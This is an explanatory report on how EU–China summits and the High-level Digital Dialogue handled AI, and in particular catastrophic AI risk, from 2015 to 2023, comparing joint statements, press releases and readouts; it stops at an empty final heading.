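# AI risk in EU–China summits and the EU–China High-level Digital Dialogue

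## What are EU–China summits and the High-level Digital Dialogue?

EU–China summits are meetings between the leaders of the European Union and the leaders of China. The first took place in 1998 and the 25th in Beijing on 24 July 2025. The High-level Digital Dialogue is a newer meeting, one level below the summits, where a vice-president of the European Commission (the EU's executive) and a Chinese vice-premier discuss only digital policy. It first met in September 2020 and again in September 2023, with artificial intelligence (AI) on the agenda both times. That agenda item can include topics from factory robots to chatbots that might help someone build a weapon. Readers need some knowledge of who attended, what they had the power to settle, and who wrote the account afterwards to work out which topics the two sides discussed.

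### Who meets whom

Two presidents represent the EU at a summit. The president of the European Council, António Costa since December 2024, speaks for the governments of the 27 member states. The president of the Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, heads the institution that proposes EU law and runs trade policy. At the 2025 summit, President Xi Jinping received the visitors and Premier Li Qiang co-chaired the meeting, according to *China and the European Union* by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Xi hosts when the summit is in Beijing, but the premier usually travels to summits in Brussels, according to The Edge Malaysia's *China's Xi declines EU invitation to anniversary summit, FT reports*.

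Sources differ on how often the summits are held. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, calls the summit annual in its *Basic Framework for Relations*, while Belga News Agency reports in *Next EU-China summit likely to be held in second half of July* that it is held every two years. The summits of June 2020, April 2022, December 2023 and July 2025 fit Belga's description better.

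Below the level of leaders, the EU and China hold many specialised dialogues, over sixty according to an EEAS factsheet and more than seventy according to the Chinese foreign ministry. Apart from the High-level Digital Dialogue, two of them matter most for digital policy. The High-level Economic and Trade Dialogue, which dates from 2008, covers trade and investment at the same political level as the Digital Dialogue. The ICT Dialogue, on information and communication technology, is a meeting of officials from the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. EEAS's *Digital Policies* describes it as annual since 2009.

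The digital dialogue overlaps with the EU–China economic dialogue. The European Commission's *EU and China discuss trade and economic relations* (2020) records that Vice-Premier Liu He led the Chinese side in the economic dialogue in July 2020. Six weeks later he co-chaired the first digital dialogue. By 2023 China had split the work between two vice-premiers, with Zhang Guoqing taking the digital dialogue on 18 September and He Lifeng the economic one. *The EU's agenda on China for the months ahead*, by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, listed the economic dialogue for a week later. Some disputes are discussed in both. At the 2023 digital dialogue, the Commission complained that European firms in China struggled to use their own industrial data, and it announced that talks on the matter would continue in the economic dialogue.

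The digital dialogue has helped prepare for meetings between EU and Chinese leaders, although it is not one of the four dialogues that the EEAS says usually precede a summit, which cover strategy, human rights, trade and people-to-people contacts. The European Commission's *EU-China* (2020) presents the first digital dialogue as preparation for a leaders' videoconference four days later, and MERICS counted the second among the preparations for the December 2023 summit.

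In June 2026 the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, and China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, opened a further channel for trade, the Trade and Investment Consultations. It has four workstreams, none of them dedicated to AI: trade and investment balancing, export controls, intellectual property and reform of the World Trade Organization. The timing of all such talks depends on political relations. Bermingham (2026) reported in *Have trade tensions scuppered EU-China talks ahead of tough Brussels decisions?* that a meeting due in Beijing on 23 June 2026 was postponed without warning as relations worsened.

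### What each side has the power to settle

The Commission's authority varies greatly by subject. It is strong on trade, because the EU treaties make trade policy an exclusive EU power and the Commission negotiates for all 27 member states on a mandate from their ministers in the Council. On AI, its authority is strong in one respect, because the EU's AI Act sets common rules for the single market and the Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that make general-purpose models. A Commission vice-president can therefore speak with authority when explaining those rules to a Chinese counterpart or comparing methods of testing models.

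National security, however, is solely the responsibility of each member state under Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union, and the AI Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. National intelligence services and defence ministries hold much of what a government knows about AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the Commission cannot offer that knowledge to Beijing. The Commission also cannot freely sign even non-binding documents. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice annulled its decision to sign one with Switzerland because the Council had not approved it.

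Export controls are an example of this division. The EU keeps a common list of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, but national authorities issue the licences. So when the two sides agreed on 16 points in October 2026, the EU promised "together with its member states" to help with difficult dual-use cases, according to *China, EU agree to keep bilateral trade ties stable, hold next meeting* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

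In China, several ministries deal with AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy, telecoms and much standard-setting. European standards officials who visited it discussed 5G, 6G, AI and quantum technology, according to SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, led the drafting of the country's 2023 rules on generative AI and reviews transfers of important data abroad. The Ministry of Commerce runs trade talks and export controls, the Ministry of Science and Technology handles research cooperation, and the foreign ministry represents China on AI at the United Nations.

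DG CONNECT's regular partner in the ICT Dialogue is China's industry ministry, which is not the chief regulator of Chinese chatbots. A vice-premier can summon both the ministry and the regulator, which is one reason the higher-level dialogue matters for AI.

### What the official texts can prove

A joint statement is a text that both sides have negotiated and agreed, and it binds them politically but seldom legally. A joint press statement has the same standing and is usually a shorter account of one meeting. For example, both sides published one when they opened trade consultations in June 2026. China's Ministry of Commerce's *Joint press statement of the China-EU Trade and Investment Consultations (TIC)* (2026) and the European Commission's *Joint press statement by Commissioner Šefčovič and Minister Wang* (2026) match almost word for word. The main difference is that each side names itself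 first. A joint text proves that both governments accepted the wording, but not that they will act on it. Later events sometimes show whether they did. In the June statement, the two sides promised another ministerial meeting in the autumn, and the ministers met in Beijing on 8 and 9 October.

After the leaders' videoconference of 14 September 2020, the EU issued a "joint press release", but the European Council's *EU-China Leaders' Meeting* (2020) attributes it to Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, von der Leyen and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, who were all on the European side of the call.

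Joint texts have also become rare. According to EEAS's *Green Transition*, the climate statement of July 2025 was the first statement that a bilateral summit had adopted in the 2020s. The public record of most meetings since 2020 therefore consists of an EU press release and a Chinese readout, and neither side has approved the other's account.

The verbs in an EU press release help show whether the EU raised a point, both sides discussed it, or both agreed on it. The European Council's *25th EU-China summit* (2025) reports that "the EU stressed" the need for reciprocity in the digital sphere, that "the leaders discussed" the war in Ukraine, and that "the leaders agreed" on a shared duty to uphold the international order. The word "stressed" doesn't indicate how China responded, and the reported agreement is only the EU's account.

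Chinese readouts tend to leave out disagreements. On 9 October 2026 Šefčovič also met He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier meets European commissioner for trade, economic security* (2026) summarises the commissioner's remarks in two sentences, one calling China an important partner and the other offering more consultation and cooperation. The EU had put its 2024 goods deficit with China at €305 billion and called the relationship "critically unbalanced", but the readout doesn't mention this complaint.

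The Commission and China's State Council, the Chinese cabinet, each published an account of the first digital dialogue, held on 10 September 2020. The Commission listed technical standards, AI, the safety of products sold online, digital taxation and research as topics. The State Council listed communications standards, AI and the safety of non-food products. Since both accounts list AI, it almost certainly came up. The Commission also wrote that it had pressed for reciprocity, fair competition and fundamental rights. The Chinese account mentions none of these demands and describes Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's co-chair, only as supporting closer digital cooperation.

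Two days before that meeting, Beijing had launched an Initiative on Global Data Security in response to an American campaign to keep Chinese firms out of telecoms and cloud networks. An unnamed EU official told the South China Morning Post that Liu had referred to the "spirit" of the initiative during the talks. Neither official account mentions it, which suggests that these accounts can omit subjects that were discussed.

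The omission of a risk from a summit text is still evidence, but its strength varies. If a joint statement does not mention a risk, the two sides did not agree any public wording on it, whatever they said in private. The omission cannot show whether one side refused the wording or nobody proposed it. When only one side issues the text, an omission means more if the rest is thorough. Readers can infer almost nothing from a four-line notice that omits AI. The EU's release on the 2025 summit covers drug precursors and the number of protected food names but not AI, which suggests that the EU did not treat AI as a priority that day. Omissions from several consecutive texts, by both sides, would be stronger evidence than any single one.

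### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier in 2023 was well behind it by 2026. The EU AI Act has an overlapping legal category, general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and it requires the makers of such models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

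Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI contributes to mass harm. The usual examples are a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, a large cyberattack on power supplies or hospitals, and the loss of human control over a system that acts on its own. In 2023, EU officials used the phrase "extreme risks" for this kind of risk.

Most of what EU and Chinese officials say about AI concerns topics other than catastrophic risk. Industrial use is about AI in factories, cars or hospitals and who profits from it. Standards are shared technical specifications that let products work together and often determine whose products sell. Ethics covers fairness, transparency and responsible use. Human rights covers harms such as face recognition that singles out a minority. Some of these harms are grave and people already suffer them, but a promise to respect rights does not commit anyone to test whether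 a new model can help design a pathogen. The categories can overlap. A shared method for running that test would be both a technical standard and a measure against catastrophic risk, so the content of a passage matters more than its label.

The word "safety" is easy to misread, because in the official accounts of both digital dialogues it refers to consumer goods. The main signed result in 2023 was an action plan between the Commission and China's customs administration on unsafe products sold online. The Chinese word *anquan* also means both "safety" and "security", so whoever writes an English readout has to choose between them.

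### Four levels of engagement

Catastrophic risk could come up in these talks at four levels. Each level requires more evidence than the one before, and other subjects have reached all four.

| Level | Evidence needed | Case from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by one side | One side's own account | The EU's call for reciprocity at the 2020 digital dialogue |
| Discussed by both | Matching accounts, or one account that records an exchange | AI in general at the same meeting |
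| Agreed in a joint text | Wording that both sides have approved | Climate change at the July 2025 summit |
| Given a standing channel | Named offices, a mandate and repeated meetings | Cross-border data flows, with meetings in August 2024 and July 2025 |

Suppose a Commission vice-president tells a Chinese vice-premier about a new model that gave testers usable advice on growing a dangerous virus. If the EU press release says only that the EU "raised concerns about AI and biological weapons", the issue is at the first level, and the vice-premier may not have discussed it. It reaches the second level if the Chinese readout reports that the two sides exchanged views on AI and biological risk. It reaches the third if the leaders issue a joint statement at the next summit that AI developers should test advanced models for this danger before release. It reaches the fourth if the statement also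 assigns the work to the head of the EU's AI Office and a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration, who meet every six months and can call each other when a model causes problems.

If the readout had mentioned only "AI governance", the case would have stayed at the first level, because that phrase could just as easily refer to copyright or labelling. The levels also don't always come in order. Two governments can open a private channel between officials without publishing a joint statement on the danger, and a joint statement can go years without anyone being assigned to carry it out.

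The ICT Dialogue was supposed to meet every year, but by September 2023 it had not met since 2020. The ministers at that month's digital dialogue agreed to restart it.

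## What did EU–China texts say about AI from 2015 to 2020?

The EU and China agreed three joint summit statements between 2015 and 2020, and none of them mentions AI. The statements do cover 5G, the digital economy, cyberspace and research, sometimes at length. Both sides listed AI among the topics of the first High-level Digital Dialogue in September 2020, but neither published any account of what was said about it.

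| Summit | Text | Digital subjects | Mentions AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015, Brussels | Joint statement | Digital economy, ICT, research | No |
| July 2016, Beijing | No joint statement | – | – |
| June 2017, Brussels | No joint statement | – | – |
| July 2018, Beijing | Joint statement | Digital economy, standards, cyberspace, research | No |
| April 2019, Brussels | Joint statement | Cyberspace, 5G, research | No |
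| June 2020, by video | No joint statement; EU press release | Fundamental rights, data protection, cybersecurity, disinformation | No |

### 2015: the digital economy and 5G

The *EU-China Summit joint statement* (2015) has 33 paragraphs, one of them about digital policy. In it the leaders acknowledged "the key role of the digital economy in their societies" and agreed to deepen their cooperation on ICT. They also set aside part of that September's economic dialogue for the subject. In a separate paragraph on research, they promised a mechanism for funding joint projects and better access to each other's research programmes, but did not name any technology.

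The leaders did write about global dangers in the same text. They called climate change "one of the greatest threats facing humanity" and adopted a separate statement on it. They also backed the talks on Iran's nuclear programme and promised regular exchanges on disarmament and non-proliferation. A summit text could therefore cover catastrophic risks when both governments already had a policy on them, but in mid-2015 neither had a policy on AI.

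Günther Oettinger, the EU's digital commissioner, and Miao Wei, China's industry minister, signed a joint declaration on 5G on 28 September at the economic dialogue in Beijing. The two sides aimed to reach a global understanding of 5G's concept, main functions, key technologies and timetable by the end of that year, according to the Commission announcement in TelecomTV's *The EU and China signed a key partnership on 5G*. They also planned to look into joint research. Xinhua's *EU, China sign key partnership on 5G* (2015) quotes the EU on "reciprocity and openness" in research funding, market access and membership of each other's 5G associations. China also promised to launch commercial 5G services by 2020, according to the State Council's *China, EU sign key partnership on 5G networks* (2015).

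The 5G declaration shows how a single technology could get its own agreement. Two officials had clear responsibility for it, there was a deadline, and companies on both sides stood to gain from one worldwide standard, since a manufacturer can sell the same phone in Munich and Chongqing only if the networks work the same way. In 2015, AI had no comparable standard for the two sides to agree on.

### 2016 and 2017: two summits without a joint statement

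The summit of 12 and 13 July 2016 ended without a joint statement. On its first day, an international tribunal in The Hague ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea. Agence Europe's *Slow progress towards a common approach to global challenges* (2016) reported that the two sides had difficulty agreeing on international questions, as they had on the sea disputes. According to Wacker (2016), the ruling and the question of whether the EU would treat China as a market economy dominated EU–China relations that year.

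That second dispute also decided the outcome in 2017. When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it accepted that other members could for a time disregard Chinese prices when calculating anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods that exporters sell abroad too cheaply. China argued that this permission would end in December 2016 and that the EU would then have to grant it "market economy status", which would have lowered many duties. The EU was worried about cheap Chinese steel. At the 2016 summit, Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker spoke of "a clear link" between the steel surplus and the status China wanted, according to Sieren's *Cards on the table*.

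The European Council's *EU-China summit, Beijing, 12-13 July 2016* (2016) records that the leaders gave guidance for the talks on an investment agreement, signed a roadmap on energy and agreed to hold another human rights dialogue that year.

In June 2017 the two sides came closer to a joint text. They had prepared a broad statement and a separate one on climate, and President Trump had just announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, which gave them both a reason to show unity. Officials told Fox Business' *EU, China Summit Ends With No Agreement on Trade* that differences over the trade wording had long delayed the closing press conference. DW's *EU, China fail to issue joint climate pact* (2017) reported that the dispute over China's trade status then blocked the joint statement. The climate text was not issued either, although both sides supported the Paris Agreement,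 as Agence Europe's *No joint EU-China statement due to difference on China's WTO status* also reported.

The next day Xinhua published the *List of Outcomes of the 19th China-EU Summit* (2017) in the name of both sides' leaders. It was not the joint statement the negotiators had been working on.

The leaders adopted the climate text in July 2018. Two attempts in 2017 had failed for reasons that "had nothing to do with climate change", according to Agence Europe's *EU and China commit in joint declaration to contributing actively*. A dispute about steel tariffs held up the text for a year, even though climate had years of diplomacy behind it and a treaty that both sides had ratified. This was issue linkage, where progress on one subject depends on concessions in another, and wording on AI risk would have been much easier to block in this way.

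### 2018: a long statement and four new channels

The two sides again agreed on a joint statement on 16 July 2018, in Beijing. Five of its 44 numbered points deal with digital policy, industry or research, and none of the five mentions AI. In the Chinese text, the EU and China (2018) agreed to open their industry associations, standards bodies and research projects in the digital economy to each other. They promised a good environment for digital business and said the ICT Dialogue would continue. They also welcomed the fourth meeting of an expert group on the digital economy and cybersecurity, and called for more cooperation on standards and on the digital transformation of industry.

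The paragraph on research marked the twentieth anniversary of the EU–China science and technology agreement. In the European Commission's English account (2018), the two sides said they would explore a roadmap for cooperation in "basic research, frontier science and key societal challenges". "Frontier science" here means advanced research in any field and is unrelated to frontier AI.

In digital policy, the leaders came closest to addressing a catastrophic risk in the paragraph on cyberspace. They promised to develop and carry out norms of responsible state behaviour as set out in UN expert reports of 2010, 2013 and 2015. The 2015 report includes a norm against damaging another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid. The agreed wording therefore already covered large cyberattacks, but it concerned the conduct of governments and did not address software that could plan or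 carry out an attack.

In the 2018 statement, the leaders also set up a vice-ministerial working group on reform of the World Trade Organization, an annual dialogue on drugs, a high-level dialogue on the circular economy and a dialogue on humanitarian aid. Both sides were evidently willing to open new channels between officials that year, so the lack of one on AI was not due to a general reluctance to do so.

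A likelier reason is that AI had no dialogue of its own, and so no officials to write a paragraph about it. Many of the paragraphs in the 2018 statement welcome the work of an existing dialogue and promise that it will continue, and the officials who run a dialogue have an interest in supplying a paragraph for the summit. This is an inference from the structure of the text, but it also fits the EU's own summary of the day, EEAS's *EU and China to deepen global strategic partnership* (2018), which covers trade, climate, oceans, Korea and Iran but not digital policy.

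### What each side was saying about AI at home

By July 2018 both governments had an AI policy. China's State Council had published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017, seven weeks after the failed summit statement. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It was mostly about industry and research, but it also called for safety assessment and for AI that people can control. A passage on global governance listed the danger of robots turning against human purposes as a problem for international study.

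The Commission published its strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, in April 2018. Its aims were to increase investment, prepare for changes in work, and establish an ethical and legal framework. An expert group appointed by the Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019, the day before that year's EU–China summit. The guidelines listed seven requirements, including human oversight and technical safety. They also included a short passage on possible long-term dangers, which the group thought improbable but worth considering.

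The EU and China therefore already knew about AI when they left it out of their joint texts. Both had even mentioned its more distant dangers in a few lines of documents that were mainly about growth and ethics. But they were not in the habit of raising AI with each other at summits.

### 2019: partner, competitor and rival

Four weeks before the April 2019 summit, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief published *EU-China – A strategic outlook*. The paper described China as a partner for cooperation on some subjects and, on others, as a party with which the EU had to find a balance of interests. It also called China an economic competitor in the race for technological leadership and "a systemic rival promoting alternative models of governance". The last phrase became famous because the EU had never used such language about China in an official policy document.

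The EU used several labels so that it could treat China differently on different subjects. In principle, this left room for cooperation on AI risk, as on climate. In practice, AI fitted all the labels. The EU and China could develop a shared test for dangerous models as partners. But European firms also competed with Chinese ones in AI, and face recognition in Xinjiang was a standard European example of what a rival system of government could do with the technology. The paper did not settle which label should take priority when they conflicted.

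5G already showed how quickly a subject could move from one label to another. The outlook called for a common EU approach to the security of 5G networks, and on 26 March the Commission asked member states to assess the risks, with the Chinese supplier Huawei at the centre of the debate. Two weeks later, EEAS's *Joint statement of the 21st EU-China summit* (2019) welcomed "progress and further exchanges" on 5G under the 2015 declaration but did not mention the security of suppliers. A joint statement can therefore welcome cooperation on a technology that one of the signatories is preparing to restrict.

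The 2019 statement does not mention AI either. Its single digital paragraph covers cyberspace and then 5G. On cyberspace, both sides recalled that international law applies and promised to work together against malicious activity, including the theft of intellectual property. The digital economy, which had its own paragraph in 2018, no longer has one. The two sides also agreed that "there should not be forced transfer of technology". Europeans had long complained that such transfers were a condition of doing business in China.

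In December 2018, China published a policy paper setting out what it wanted from its relationship with the EU. According to Digital Watch's *China issues a policy paper on the European Union*, China asked for good use of the EU–China Cyber Taskforce, for UN norms on state behaviour in cyberspace and for reform of internet governance. The first two also appear in the joint statement four months later, which suggests that its wording on cyberspace reflected both Chinese and European priorities.

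Within three months of the summit, China and the EU accepted common wording on AI in a larger forum, the G20 group of major economies. At Osaka in June 2019, G20 leaders welcomed non-binding AI principles that drew on work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The principles cover fairness, transparency, accountability, and the safety and security of AI systems over their whole life. China was thus willing to sign general wording on AI safety in 2019. The public record does not show whether the bilateral texts lacked such wording because neither side proposed it or because both saw the G20 as the better place for it.

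### June 2020: rights and "new digital technologies"

The next summit took place by video on 22 June 2020, after the pandemic forced the two sides to postpone a March meeting in Beijing. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2020) reported that they agreed no joint statement, because further progress would require "reciprocity and trust". The main evidence is therefore the EU's press release.

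Michel and von der Leyen (2020), in *EU-China Summit*, gave digital policy three sentences. They described the summit as a chance to discuss the importance of the digital sector. They said the EU "stressed" that new digital technologies must develop alongside respect for fundamental rights and data protection, and "raised" unresolved issues on cybersecurity and disinformation. They did not name AI, though it was surely among the technologies the EU had in mind, since the Commission had published a white paper on regulating it four months earlier.

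The rest of the release is detailed. It covers subsidies, steel, farm exports and Hong Kong, and names three prisoners whose cases the EU had raised. The omission therefore suggests that AI was not among the topics the EU most wanted to be seen raising that day.

### The first High-level Digital Dialogue

Vestager and Liu met online on 10 September 2020. Three other commissioners joined her: Mariya Gabriel for research, Thierry Breton for the internal market and Didier Reynders for justice. The European Commission listed four vice-ministers on the Chinese side: Wang Zhijun for industry, Wang Lingjun for customs, Huang Wei for science and Liao Min for finance.

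The Chinese team matched the agenda closely. The industry ministry dealt with technical standards, customs with unsafe products sold online, the science ministry with research and the finance ministry with digital taxes. AI was the only item on the Commission's list that no single ministry clearly led, since the industry and science ministries both had a share in it. No listed official came from the Cyberspace Administration or the foreign ministry. A discussion of AI with these officials would naturally have turned to industry, standards and research.

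The Commission wrote that it had presented its digital strategy and that the two sides had explained their views "on topics where their approaches differ". It had published the strategy in February 2020 with a white paper on AI, in which it proposed binding rules for high-risk uses, for example in health care and transport. Vestager had presented the white paper, so she probably described it to Liu, though neither account confirms this. The Commission's release on the second dialogue, in September 2023, does include a short passage on what it told the Chinese side about AI, according to EUbusiness' *EU, China meet for high-level digital dialogue* (2023).

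The two accounts of the 2020 meeting differ most in what they present as agreed. The Commission recorded a single agreement, to continue the exchanges, and quoted Vestager on the need to address "divergences". China's State Council reported much more common ground, saying both sides agreed that closer exchanges were very important during the pandemic and called for practical cooperation "while reserving differences". It also recorded promises by Liu, absent from the Commission's account, of a favourable environment for market competition, stronger protection of intellectual property and more international cooperation on digital science.

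*EU-China Summit September 14*, an unofficial account in Eurasia Review, cites unnamed sources who called the meeting "remarkably frank" and said it included detailed discussions of AI. If they are right, the official texts leave out most of what the two sides said about AI. The article warrants some caution, however, because it also presents China's data security initiative as a reply to EU data protection law rather than to the American campaign.

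Gómez-Hernández and García García, who research EU–China relations and technology, later wrote in *Anti-scale regulations* that the meeting showed interest on both sides in cooperating on AI, in contrast to a cooler tone in 2023. They cite Liu's promise on competition and intellectual property as evidence of China's interest. That promise was about the digital economy in general, so it doesn't show that Liu wanted to work with the EU on AI in particular, still less on its risks. The fact that both sides put AI on the agenda is better evidence of interest.

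The leaders' videoconference with Xi four days later gave the best indication of priorities. According to the EU's account, published by the European Council, the leaders agreed to continue the digital dialogue and looked forward to "concrete progress on ICT standards, product safety and research and innovation". All three had been on Vestager's agenda, but its other two items, AI and digital taxation, were missing from the leaders' list. Digital taxation was a matter for negotiations at the OECD. The EU was still writing its own AI law, and the Commission did not propose the AI Act until April 2021, so in 2020 it could explain its plans but had little to negotiate with.

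On the same call, the leaders set up a High-Level Environment and Climate Dialogue. IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, reported that they also agreed to "establish" the digital dialogue, but according to the EU text they were continuing it. The difference has little practical importance because neither version gives the dialogue a timetable or a mandate on AI.

The leaders also planned a longer document that could have covered AI. In 2019 they promised to adopt a new agenda for cooperation by the next summit, to replace one that ran until 2020. In September 2020 the EU said it would conclude the new agenda only after significant progress on the investment agreement. This was issue linkage again, this time applied openly by the EU. The two sides concluded the investment talks in principle on 30 December, but they had not adopted a new agenda by the end of the year.

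### How far AI risk had come by the end of 2020

At the September dialogue, both sides discussed AI in general, which places it at the second of the four levels. The EU's concern for fundamental rights reached only the first level, a point raised by one side. The EU raised this concern about digital technologies as a whole and did not publicly single out AI.

No EU–China joint statement from 2015 to 2020 mentions catastrophic risk from AI, and neither do the EU's releases on the June and September 2020 leaders' calls or the two accounts of the digital dialogue. This is strong evidence that the two sides had no agreed position on it. It is also fairly good evidence that the EU did not press the matter, since its releases list many other complaints.

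It is weak evidence that either side would have refused to talk. The best-known language model of 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, could write fluent paragraphs but often got simple facts wrong, and few governments saw such systems as a possible cause of mass harm. The EU and China had made much more progress on large cyberattacks by then, with agreed wording in 2018 and 2019 and a taskforce that dated from 2012. Officials could have added AI to that work without creating a new body, but the taskforce's public mandate covered what states do in cyberspace and did not extend to the companies that build AI models.

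## Were extreme AI risks discussed in Beijing in 2023?

EU officials planned to raise extreme risks from AI with China in September 2023 and probably did, but no published account shows that China discussed them. Before the second High-level Digital Dialogue, the officials told a newspaper that it would be useful to talk with China about biohazards, cyber risks and human extinction. Věra Jourová, who co-chaired the meeting for the Commission, spoke of "extreme risks" in Beijing that day. The Commission left the subject out of its press release, and Xinhua left it out of its English readout. At the December summit, leaders on both sides described AI as a matter of global importance without naming any disaster it might cause.

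### Three years without a meeting

Relations broke down six months after the first digital dialogue. On 22 March 2021 the EU imposed sanctions on four Chinese officials and a police body over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, its first such measures against China since 1989. China responded the same day with sanctions on ten Europeans, including five members of the European Parliament, and on four organisations, one of which was MERICS.

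The investment agreement of December 2020 needed the Parliament's consent to take effect. On 20 May 2021 the Parliament voted 599 to 30 not to consider it while China's sanctions were in force. Late that year China also blocked imports from Lithuania, which had let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius with "Taiwanese" in its name.

The EU and China held no summit in 2021. Their leaders met by video on 1 April 2022, five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, called the meeting a "dialogue of the deaf", mainly because of China's stance on the invasion, according to *A Muted EU-China Summit*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS.

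The two sides therefore held no digital dialogue in the months when many governments began to take extreme risks from AI seriously. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023.

On a visit to Beijing in April 2023, Ursula von der Leyen announced that the digital and economic dialogues would resume and should meet as soon as possible (von der Leyen, 2023, *Remarks by President von der Leyen at the press conference*). She described the approach as "de-risking through diplomacy". The problems she listed included obstacles for European exporters, China's data requirements and the leak of technologies with military uses. She did not mention AI, so the digital dialogue resumed mainly as a forum for economic disputes.

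### A panel of experts and a tariff threat in one speech

On 10 September, von der Leyen told the other G20 leaders in New Delhi that Europe and its partners should develop a "new global framework" for AI risks (von der Leyen, 2023, *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*). Three days later, in her annual State of the Union speech to the European Parliament, she recalled a warning by AI developers and academics about "the risk of extinction from AI" and called for a global panel of scientists, technology firms and independent experts (ANSA, 2023).

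Her model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body whose scientists review published climate research. It does no new research and sets no rules. Governments approve the scientists' summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to dispute the basic facts later. A similar panel on AI could have suited the EU and China, because two governments can agree on what an AI model can do without agreeing on how a state should treat its citizens.

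The comparison also has weaknesses. Climate scientists work mostly with public data, while much of the evidence on dangerous AI models is inside companies and security agencies. The IPCC takes six or seven years over each full assessment, whereas von der Leyen, quoted by Digital Watch, wanted a "fast and globally coordinated response". She also wanted to build on the Hiroshima Process, the AI work of the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China. Digital Watch traces the idea of an IPCC for AI back to at least 2018, when President Emmanuel Macron of France promoted it at a UN forum in Paris.

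Von der Leyen announced an investigation into Chinese subsidies for electric vehicles in the same speech, which could lead to extra tariffs. TechNode's *China and the EU discuss AI and cross-border data transfers* (2023) noted that she did so on 13 September, five days before the digital dialogue. Beijing called the investigation a "protectionist act" and warned that it would harm economic relations, according to Reuters' *China and EU Hold Talks on AI, Cross-Border Data Flow* (2023). No source shows that China held back on AI in response, but Chinese officials had a new reason to spend the meeting on market access.

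### What EU officials wanted to raise

The clearest statement of the EU's intentions is in the South China Morning Post's *In whirlwind China trip, EU digital boss will pitch AI global governing*, published shortly before the meeting. A senior EU official admitted that Brussels and Beijing were "far apart" but described China as an important global player in a technology that was advancing exponentially. "We need to discuss the extreme risks," the official said, and how to deal with them through global governance. Officials mentioned dangers that AI developers had pointed out, including biohazards, cyber risks and extinction. Jourová was to promote the panel modelled on the climate panel.

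The extinction warning was a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published in May. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including several from China. The newspaper illustrated the biological and chemical danger with a 2022 experiment in which an AI system for finding medicines designed 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in six hours. The researchers had reversed the part of the system that normally steers it away from toxic compounds. The molecules existed only on a computer, and someone would still have had to make one to use it as a weapon. The system was a specialised tool, unlike the general-purpose models that prompted the May warning.

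Jourová, a Czech politician whose own portfolio was values and transparency, had only recently taken over the digital duties of Margrethe Vestager, who was on leave to run for president of the European Investment Bank. Jourová had 24 hours in Beijing, where she was also due to sign an agreement on consumer safety, pass on European businesses' complaints and object to the use of AI to watch Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The newspaper expected more disputes than agreements.

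### Two accounts of the meeting

Jourová and Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing met in Beijing on 18 September 2023. The European Commission published a press release, and Xinhua published China's account in English as *Chinese vice premier stresses high-level opening up in digital area* (2023).

| Topic | European Commission | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Both sides exchanged views; the EU presented the AI Act | In the list of topics, without detail |
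| AI and human rights | The EU stressed ethical use and respect for rights | Not mentioned |
| Extreme AI risks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Expert panel | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Online platforms | The EU explained its new laws | Only "development and policy in the digital area" |
| Data | The EU complained about limits on industrial data | In the list of topics, without detail |
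| Technical standards | The EU supported global, compatible standards | In the list of topics, without detail |
| Business conditions | The EU urged China to be fair and reciprocal | Both sides agreed to foster an open, non-discriminatory environment |
| De-risking | The EU explained its policy | Not mentioned |
| Product safety | Both sides welcomed a signed action plan | In the list of topics, without detail |
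| Research | In the list of topics, without detail | Not mentioned |
| ICT Dialogue | Both sides agreed to resume it | Not mentioned |

The accounts agree on most of the agenda but differ on the mood. The Commission described a "frank discussion". Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, said the two sides had "distinct approaches and systems" on AI and data. IAPP's *EU, China discuss AI, more during digital dialogue* (2023), a notice by an association of privacy professionals, identifies him as the speaker. Xinhua reported that both sides saw "broad common interests and strong complementarity", and summarised Jourová's remarks as praise for the prospects of cooperation.

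Each side presented its own complaint about business conditions as the main point. The Commission wanted European firms to have better access to China. The word "non-discriminatory" in the Chinese account could equally refer to the treatment of Huawei and ZTE. Three months earlier, Breton had urged EU countries to keep these Chinese telecoms suppliers out of their 5G networks.

The Commission's omission of extreme risks is harder to explain, because its officials had just told a newspaper how much the subject mattered. The release even mentions workshops on unsafe products. Its paragraph on the AI talks covers the AI Act, ethics and human rights, with a reference to "recent UN reports", and its background notes add only that the EU works on AI governance through the Act, the G7 and the UN. Officials often draft such releases before a meeting, so the text may reflect what the Commission wanted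 Europeans to read more than what the two sides spent their time discussing.

Time was probably short as well. *Diplomatic relationship-building in the age of generative AI* (Xia, 2024) cites diplomats who said that EU–China negotiations often last three hours but that interpreting leaves only about 45 minutes of effective discussion. If the September meeting followed that pattern, its ten or so topics would have averaged less than five minutes each. An official could have raised a concern about biological weapons in that time, but the two sides could hardly have worked out how to test a model for that risk.

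### Jourová on extreme risks and Xinjiang

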